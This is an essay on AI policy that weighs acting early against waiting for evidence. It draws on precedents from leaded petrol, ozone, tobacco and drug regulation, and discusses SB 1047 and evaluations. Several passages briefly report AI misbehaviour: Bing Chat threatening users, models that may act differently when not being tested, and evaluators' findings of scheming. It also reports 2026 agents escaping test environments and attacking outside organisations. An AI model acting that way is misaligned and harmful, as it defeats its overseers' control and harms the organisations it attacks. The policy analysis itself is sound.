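Leaded petrol is a closer parallel, because the warnings came first. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), many experts at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925 predicted that it would harm health. Oil companies were just beginning to sell it widely, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. For decades afterwards, the industry and people it paid did almost all the research, and they described the lead in people's bodies as normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that lead levels were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Waiting for evidence had allowed the industry to control the available evidence. But people had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous,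 so the experts of 1925 were predicting the effects of a familiar poison in a new setting.

Governments have also acted on a forecast of a new kind of harm. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosols containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. This precedent supports the critics' case better than the tobacco one does. It also sets a high standard of evidence, since chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and measure the gases in the air. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how an AI system would escape human control.

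The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gave two other examples of foreseeable disasters. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980, although it had been quiet for over a century, and the FBI had information about terrorists training for attacks with aircraft before September 2001. Neither example is as useful as the ozone case. Geologists had studied deposits from the volcano's earlier eruptions, so they had a record to work from. The importance of the FBI's information is much easier to see after the attacks than it was beforehand, among all the warnings that came to nothing.

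The comparison with tobacco works better for harms that AI may already be causing. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who said there was no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called action against it a solution in search of a problem. Researchers can look for people whom a biased system has turned down for a job or a loan. But if companies keep the necessary data to themselves, a shortage of evidence may reflect their secrecy more than a lack of harm.

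Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made a related complaint about Rishi Sunak's refusal to "rush to regulate". In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the idea that nobody understood AI "overly bleak", since researchers had spent years studying its social and ethical risks. He expected a government that waited to react to harms one by one without questioning the companies' business models. He preferred laws that start from a society's values, such as bans on discrimination and the European data protection rules of 1995. Legislators wrote these without knowing what AI would later do, but a ban on discrimination in hiring can apply whether a manager or an AI model rejects the applicant.

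This is a good answer to the claim that lawmakers must understand a technology before they regulate its effects, but it works less well for catastrophes. A person who has suffered discrimination can sue and perhaps receive compensation, but a court can't do much after a disaster that kills millions. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer commenting on the same speech, took nearly the opposite view to Mittelstadt's. He doubted that people could learn much about long-term risks without data, because extrapolation is often no better than guessing. He wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis instead, but he thought regulation might be necessary if the companies refused to share their data.

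### How the evidence can be skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that AI research overlooks some dangers even when nobody is trying to hide them. A policymaker who acts only on published evidence will then overlook them too.

Companies sometimes know more than they publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Other developers therefore couldn't learn much from the episode, and Microsoft had little commercial reason to help them.

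Some effects are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or weaker abilities, which a test for insults would not detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many mostly measured a model's general capability. A developer could make a model more capable, see its safety score rise, and wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

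Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect the engineers' warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that years of apparently harmless AI releases could have the same effect. But Challenger is an awkward example for them, because earlier shuttle flights had already shown damage to the seals that later failed, and managers discounted that evidence. Requiring stronger evidence from the people who said it was safe to launch might have saved the crew.

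Who does the research also matters. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Another found that 100 influential machine learning papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 signatories of a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the call did not disclose.

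Such ties are a good reason to check a researcher's work, but they don't show that it is wrong. The distortion can also exaggerate the danger. As Leicht noted, frightening results can be good publicity for developers, and many evaluators depend on funders who already worry about catastrophe. Skewed evidence is therefore a reason to collect better evidence, since the present evidence could make AI look either too safe or too dangerous.

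### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want the law to help collect evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. For AI, a process rule might require a developer to report its test results, and a substantive rule might forbid it from releasing a model that did badly.

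Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, because lawmakers who don't know which models are dangerous may ban the wrong ones. But the same ignorance is a reason to pass a process rule now, because the reports it requires will help lawmakers find out. The Center for AI Policy went further and argued that even if present evaluations were "no better than junk", the government should require analysis and reporting so that it could design better rules later.

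Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures of this kind:

| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies risks, evaluates models and recommends good practice |
| Documentation | Registration of advanced models; their intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
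| Accountability | Access to these documents, in full for the authorities and redacted for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The European Union had nine of the measures in full and five in part. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one in full, a government institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, although many people on all sides had been praising outside testing for more than a year.

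Casper and colleagues explain why the measures, which depend heavily on paperwork, might change what companies do. Lawyers often advise staff not to write about a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that investigates a danger thoroughly can therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. If every developer has to document its risks, none can gain an advantage by staying ignorant. Courts could also compare a careless developer's records with a careful one's, which would encourage companies to keep up with the industry's best practices.

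Companies might object that the rules are a burden, or that they will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. If lawmakers eventually impose limits because of the reports, that is how evidence-based policy should work. A person can coherently say that lawmakers know too little to restrict AI, but it is odd to say so while opposing an easy way for them to learn more.

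Still, process rules are not always as mild as Casper and colleagues suggest. A company may have to delay a release until an independent assessment is finished. If courts compare developers' records, a practice that one company adopted voluntarily can become the standard by which a jury judges the others. David Sacks had a similar worry about Trump's voluntary reviews. A company with nothing to hide could therefore oppose a process rule because it expects the rule to work as a substantive one.

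Casper and colleagues also defended rules that apply only above a certain training budget or amount of computing power. They acknowledged that both are poor measures of risk, but thought the worst likely result was some unnecessary paperwork. That accounts for models the rules include by mistake, but not for those they miss, such as most of the Claude models released in 2026. A rule meant to gather evidence will gather little if it exempts most of a leading developer's new models.

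People who fear an imminent catastrophe have a more basic objection, which is that a report can reveal a danger without giving anyone the power to stop it. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may justify postponing substantive limits, so they are closer to moderate supporters of evidence-first policy than to people who want a halt. They disagree with the moderates mainly about whether the law should compel developers to provide the evidence.

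### Who has to prove what

Gabriel Alfour, a ControlAI adviser, thinks testing concedes the most important point before anyone runs a test. He attacked Apollo's theory of change in an essay he probably wrote in early 2026. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, his ally in the 2023 dispute over responsible scaling.

Alfour starts from the fact that leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. He thinks such deep disagreement about an extinction risk calls for caution, so companies that want to continue should have to prove, beyond a shadow of doubt, that their research won't kill everyone. He argues that testing organisations instead put the burden of proof on the public, by assuming that a company may continue until somebody shows that a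 particular model is dangerous. They then spend public and charitable money trying to meet that burden.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't certify systems as safe, so a model can pass its tests and go on sale without anyone having shown that it is safe. Alfour objects to this. He adds that many experts expect the greatest danger during development, before a pre-release test would begin.

Alfour (2026) would rather warn lawmakers directly than wait for a test result to persuade them. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he argued that most lawmakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence, or of what it would take to prevent it. If he is right, evaluators are refining their evidence for people who haven't yet heard the basic claim.

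His account of the burden of proof describes voluntary testing well, but it fits if-then commitments less well, because these shift the burden to the developer once there are signs of danger. Until then, development continues by default, and protection depends on the tests detecting those signs.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a sequel to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify*, argues that evaluations can't establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, reliably predict what future models will do or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. It recommends against relying on them as the main way of keeping AI safe. These limits support Alfour's complaint, but they also mean that no developer could meet his standard. To somebody who thinks the risk is small, Alfour's burden of proof therefore amounts to a ban and will be no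 more attractive than one.

One reader of the essay replied that evaluators hadn't put the burden of proof on the public. In countries such as Britain and the United States, people may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade legislators to pass it. The reader compared AI with medicines. Americans could once sell whatever drugs they liked, and regulation grew gradually until, in 1962, the government made manufacturers prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The reader thought this was possible only because of earlier laws and the public outcry after a disaster, and that evaluators are trying to prepare the way for AI regulation much faster than happened with drugs.

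The reader was right about the general pattern but combined two changes that came 24 years apart. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines, but let companies sell new ones without testing them. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize it only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, and passed it in 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency didn't object.

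The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States. The amendments required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a drug without waiting for approval if the FDA did not object.

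This history gives the reader some support. The inspectors who recovered the elixir were already in place because of the 1906 law, and the only rule they could use was a labelling requirement, which Casper and colleagues would class as a process rule. The history also shows how badly gradual regulation can go. The stronger bill had been before Congress for years, but it passed only after more than 100 people had died. An AI catastrophe might be too large for anyone to learn from.

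The thalidomide case is also a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The manufacturer applied to sell the drug in the United States in 1960, more than a year before doctors linked it to birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, didn't know about that danger, but she kept the drug off the market because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. If the law had required her to prove that thalidomide was harmful, she would probably have had to allow its sale. Putting the burden on the developer can therefore protect people from dangers that nobody has thought to test for, the kind that Barnett and Thiergart worry evaluators will miss.

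But Kelsey could ask for studies that a drug company knew how to run. Researchers can give a drug to animals, then to a limited number of volunteers, and observe the effects. They have no agreed equivalent for an AI system that might behave differently when it detects that it isn't being tested. Until someone develops one, regulators under a law modeled on the FDA's rules would have to accept weaker evidence of safety than Alfour wants, or keep many models off the market indefinitely.

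### Getting used to alarming results

Another objection is that repeatedly running tests without consequences may make it seem normal to ignore alarming results. Leicht thought the usual practice was "getting everyone used to not reacting". An evaluator reports that a new model can scheme or help with a cyberattack, journalists write about it, and the company releases the model anyway. Evaluators rarely recommend whether to release a model, partly because they know they have little say.

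Leicht saw two ways to interpret the results, and thought both hurt evaluators' credibility. If the models were already seriously dangerous, which Leicht didn't believe, it was a scandal that companies were still releasing them, and evaluators should have been demanding that they stop. If the results were only early signs of what later models might do, the releases were acceptable but didn't justify such dramatic language. When a dangerous model did arrive, opponents of regulation could point out that evaluators had sounded worried about OpenAI's o1, which was released anyway and did no substantial harm.

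It may be reasonable, not complacent, for people to lose confidence in warnings like these. Suppose somebody thinks an alarming result is equally likely to mean a 14% chance of serious, visible harm or a 2% chance. If ten models with such results go on sale and none causes such harm, that person should lower the probability of the 14% interpretation from 50% to about 21%.

This reasoning doesn't hold for warnings about future models. If a result only meant that models were improving quickly at a dangerous task, ten harmless releases are almost no evidence of whether the warning was right. Leicht therefore wanted each evaluation labeled as concerning either the present model or the direction of progress. He also wanted it to lead to a clear recommendation, somewhere between releasing the model without limits and not releasing it at all, though someone other than the evaluators could make that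 recommendation. Outsiders could then check later who had raised a false alarm.

This would help, but it would also give evaluators more to lose. An organisation that told a company not to release a model might lose access to the next one. If it was wrong, critics could point to a much clearer failure than if it had only expressed vague concern. Leicht also offered no measurements of how officials or the public react to repeated warnings, so habituation remains a plausible prediction.

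Evaluations may be useful even if the public ignores them. In an online exchange collected in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that no scientific result would replace advocacy, because people know too little about advanced AI to understand what a result means without explanation. She thought findings needed to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to understand what is happening. An expert who follows the details is less likely than a newspaper reader to become numb to the results. But informing experts achieves only part of what advocates of evaluations hoped for, since Apollo had expected demonstrations to influence officials and the public.

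### The record of false alarms

If false alarms are common, precaution may waste a lot of money and goodwill. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators had acted on a danger that didn't exist. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation or a baseless scare. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

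Only four cases qualified. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The FDA was also slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills dangerous microbes.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Some writers had dismissed the danger from acid rain, for example, but a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In about another third, the science was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the action had involved a trade-off between two real dangers. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms were "few and far between" compared with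 warnings that governments had wrongly ignored, and that fear of false alarms was no reason to avoid justified precautions.

The count is much weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and other works, many by authors who wanted to expose environmental scares. Because nobody sampled precautionary rules, the study shows only how many of those accusations met a strict definition, not what share of the rules were mistakes.

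The definition also made false alarms hard to find. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the study as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that this version had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true. The Scientific Alliance, a group hostile to the precautionary principle, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that a scare didn't count unless regulators had acted on it. This excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. No agency restricted the vaccine, but the claim still did harm because frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

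Mistaken bans are especially hard to discover. If a regulator allows a dangerous product, people get hurt and somebody may eventually trace the cause. But nobody uses a safe product that was blocked, so nobody learns that it was safe. The same would be true of an AI model that a government kept off the market. Two of the four confirmed false alarms, the extra corn and the vaccinations, didn't involve restricting a product, so they are little help in estimating how often such restrictions are mistaken.

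The comparison with ignored warnings has a similar problem, because the case studies can't show whether waiting for proof goes wrong more often than acting early. They show convincingly that waiting has sometimes done terrible damage, but most of the cases in the two volumes are warnings that governments ignored. According to the European Environment Agency, the project's editors chose the cases with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to environmental and occupational health. For the first volume, in 2001, the editors also invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but found none they considered suitable.

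The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Health officials had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. The government set aside $135 million to produce vaccines and vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

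A member of the committee advising on the vaccine had suggested producing it but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, much like an if-then commitment. Some of his colleagues rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They were thinking of 1957, when the flu arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began.

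The objection to storing the vaccine in 1976 was sound, even though storing it would have turned out to be the better choice. Waiting for a clear sign works only if there is enough time to act after it appears. Vaccinating a country takes months. Passing an AI law might take two years, by Transformer's estimate, and developers now release much more capable models several times within that period.

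## The case for evidence before binding limits

Waiting for a clear sign of danger can leave too little time to act, but a law based on a wrong guess can also do harm. University researchers, critics of forecasting and technology investors have all made this point. Some of them would make companies disclose more about their models now, while others would leave existing law alone until somebody shows that AI has created a new kind of danger.

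### What the academics asked for

On 24 September 2024, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursued "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the danger they wanted to prevent.

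They never defined "highly committal", but they did want governments to do something. They thought a registry of capable models might help, and they wanted an early warning system that would test models in the laboratory and track misuse after release. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and hoped the warnings would come before those models crossed "predefined red lines". Their proposal is closer to an if-then commitment than to Howard Lutnick's wish for tests without regulation.

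Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, also worried about the number of bills. She counted about 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more in the states, and thought many were too rushed to account for unforeseen consequences (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*).

In July 2025, all 17 signatories and three others published a longer article in *Science* that put more emphasis on using policy to produce evidence. Rishi Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they wanted to avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose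 more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily people could misuse it. Doing so breaks most developers' terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

Much of this overlaps with the process rules Casper and colleagues proposed. The academics and some of their best-known critics therefore disagree less about what the law should do now than their rhetoric suggests. One remaining difference is that the Science article proposes incentives for developers to test their models, whereas Casper and colleagues would require risk assessments.

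### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon, and 20 finish it using an internet search engine. If 23 finish with a model's help, the model has added only 3, and restricting it would achieve little. Controls on laboratory materials would probably do more. If 60 finish, the model has added 40, and the case for restricting it is much stronger.

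How much a model adds depends on which existing tools it is compared with. Suppose 20 novices can finish a task without AI, and developers then release five models in succession, each letting 6 more novices finish than the one before. The total rises to 50. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already on sale, although AI has added 30 successes altogether. A regulator deciding whether to block the fifth model needs to know that it adds 6, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate AI needs the total of 30.

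Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defined marginal risk more strictly. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) described it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. His example was the early internet, which brought new threats such as worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer. He wanted to keep the existing rules for computer systems until researchers understood what AI added, and said that leading academics had already proposed this approach.

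The academics had proposed a broader definition. A model that tripled the number of people able to make a known poison would clearly add risk under their definition, but might not under Casado's, because poisoning is an old danger. Casado also left out their requests for more transparency and an early warning system.

Casado was one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the outcome, and Brice quoted him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He thought investors should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't lead it, and admitted that he had led it over SB 1047. He particularly disliked making developers liable for harm, which he said might be worth doing for AI but would depart from 30 to 40 years of software policy.

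### Why probabilities of catastrophe may not justify a law

Arvind Narayanan, who signed both of the academics' publications, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor object to one kind of evidence. In their July 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that governments shouldn't base laws on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

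Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

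A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably, by a standard scoring method, that the first forecaster was better.

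A government has to justify legal restrictions to the people who bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They wanted policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claims that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The reader thought policies should also do good if the risk was high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but other people may reasonably think that a company needs to justify exposing them to a grave danger.

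Their argument is convincing against a law that depends on a particular probability. It would also undermine using the earlier calculation about binding tests to settle policy, since people would have to agree on *p*. But precaution doesn't always need a number. Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide without estimating how likely it was to cause harm.

### What early limits could cost

Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions on AI could make society less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI would transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They preferred resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, work whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot or a website.

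They opposed policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring a licence to build it or banning open-weight models. If most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the companies with those models would have the deep access that safety research needs. Malicious developers could also ignore the licensing rules, which would become harder to enforce as training costs fell.

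Resilience works better against misuse than against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that some of the measures they favoured, including open releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one arrived. They advised governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Other supporters of evidence-first policy worry that rules will target the wrong models. Bommasani and colleagues complained in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing-power cut-offs in American and European rules. The 2026 Claude models that fell below the 10²⁶ cut-off support this complaint, but they show only that computing power was a poor measure. A rule based on tested abilities might have covered them.

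Investors fear that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. A large company can spread compliance costs over far more sales than a start-up can. SB 1047 limited this problem by exempting models that were cheaper to train, but a start-up that builds on a large open model would still suffer if the developer stopped releasing it. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, argued in its podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that legal uncertainty was already discouraging open-source releases and pushing developers towards Chinese models.

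Restrictions can also delay benefits. Casado gave the examples of cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors, and he suggested that the best policy for human welfare might be to invest aggressively in AI. The cars are an awkward example for an opponent of early rules, because the technology succeeded even though California requires companies to get state permits to run driverless cars on public roads. The permits may still have slowed the companies down.

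Finally, false alarms can damage regulators' credibility. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Casado pointed out that companies had since released far more powerful models with little effect on security threats. He also said that deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, had not swung the 2024 US election as many had feared. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their study of 78 election deepfakes, which concluded that political misinformation was "not an AI Problem".

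These examples are evidence against confident predictions of particular harms. They are weaker evidence about the downsides of precaution, since OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after about nine months. Casado wrote in December 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so his claim about security threats is out of date.

In his 2005 book Laws of Fear, Cass Sunstein objected more generally that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because doing nothing can also cause grave harm and the principle therefore forbids inaction as well as action. He thought the principle seemed helpful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Keeping a new medicine off the market, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. Blocking an AI model might likewise prevent one attack while depriving defenders of a tool for finding flaws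 in their software.

This is a good objection to a rule that considers only the danger of acting, but not to the modest principle in the Rio Declaration. Sunstein also made an exception for catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate. He thought it could make sense to guard against them, as long as the precautions were not too costly and didn't create similar dangers. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the better they argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, the more closely AI fits the exception. Their best reply is that restrictions would create serious dangers of their own, but that is also a forecast.

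### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the academics published their statement. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". But Transformer quotes him as also saying that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public.

These statements are consistent only if evidence can include something short of a catastrophe, such as a test result, a minor incident or a clear trend in what models can do. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress came closer to counting only deaths that had already happened when they urged Newsom to veto the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough, so the veto left unclear when he would support a stricter law.

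Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is harder to defend than the principle that evidence should come before binding limits. The safety plans and tests the bill required would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. He had better reasons to object to other parts of the bill, such as the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The later Claude models are evidence for this point, because the bill used a cut-off of 10²⁶ operations as well as the cost of training. The legislature could have corrected the cut-off and kept the tests.

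A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law based on disclosure. Then, on 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency. The bill he vetoed had included some of these measures. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) attributes this "change of tune" to growing public alarm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside organisations, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

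Newsom acted before a catastrophe, as he had promised, but only after real attacks. He also had to act during a panic, when careful lawmaking is harder. Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate to succeed him, called the kill switch "a gimmick" and warned against rushing into bad regulation, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). People who want to avoid hasty rules therefore have a reason to write some rules before an incident. In November, Newsom released a report on how the state could strengthen its oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026).

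### What evidence would be enough?

Critics of the 2024 statement suspected that some of its signatories would never find the evidence sufficient. Casper and colleagues criticised the undisclosed industry ties of five signatories, who were Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the group behind the statement added a note saying that several people had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies. The Science article disclosed more, including Fei-Fei Li's position at World Labs and Ion Stoica's at Databricks.

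Readers should have known about these ties from the start, though the registry and transparency the signatories favoured would have created work for some of those companies.

Casper and colleagues also called the statement's four milestones "unworkably vague". The milestones were a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Nobody could say when researchers would have done enough to meet them, so an opponent of regulation could keep asking for better research indefinitely. A public database of AI risks, for example, already existed when the statement appeared and arguably met the first milestone.

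The blueprint was the most promising part, because it would set out in advance what governments should do if models gained certain abilities or caused certain harms. Transformer noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment, and challenged everyone who wanted evidence-based policy to name the evidence that would justify action. It suggested that people who refused might simply want to prevent regulation.

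The 2025 article did not meet this challenge because it named no level of ability or harm that would justify a binding limit. It noted that governments already use if-then rules in fiscal policy and disaster planning, and that such rules let people agree on a response even if they disagree about when they will need it, but it left the details to future work.

In October 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* came somewhat closer, though it dealt only with emergencies. It proposed requiring governors to have objective, verifiable findings before using emergency powers over AI. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined. That standard would rule out some weak evidence, but a governor would still have to decide which findings were serious enough.

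This vagueness has a fair defence, since Transformer itself thought it was too early to put specific thresholds into law. But a sceptic can name a provisional threshold and revise it later. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project said which METR finding would change their minds, and by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor put a similar challenge to the other side in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for their newsletter. They asked supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. Without a clear stopping point, they expected demands for government power to grow as models improved. Their request is reasonable, and a well-written if-then commitment could meet both challenges by stating what triggers a restriction and how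 far it goes.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that precaution is sometimes justified, though it needs a stronger case than other policies, and conceded that attackers can use a new ability without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. They considered voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They still opposed restricting who could have powerful AI, because rivals could match the most advanced models within months. But a few months can be valuable if banks and utilities use them to repair their systems.

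Narayanan kept his broader view during 2026. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades. In October, he again made the case for AI as a normal technology in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an interview with Klein (2026). In November, two long-standing critics of technological doom-saying took a similar position in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They dismissed the idea that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted of their own volition, but agreed that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own and that governments need to deal with the risk.

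OpenAI changed its position more than Newsom did. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Both changes came after AI agents had attacked other organisations. Neither Newsom nor OpenAI had said beforehand that such an attack would be enough evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor had not said it would be too little.

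## Whether test results have led to restrictions before harm

Supporters of if-then commitments expected alarming test results to lead to safeguards before anyone was hurt, while critics such as Alfour and Leicht expected companies to carry on much as before. Events since May 2025 partly support both predictions, though most of the well-documented decisions come from one company, Anthropic.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

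In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

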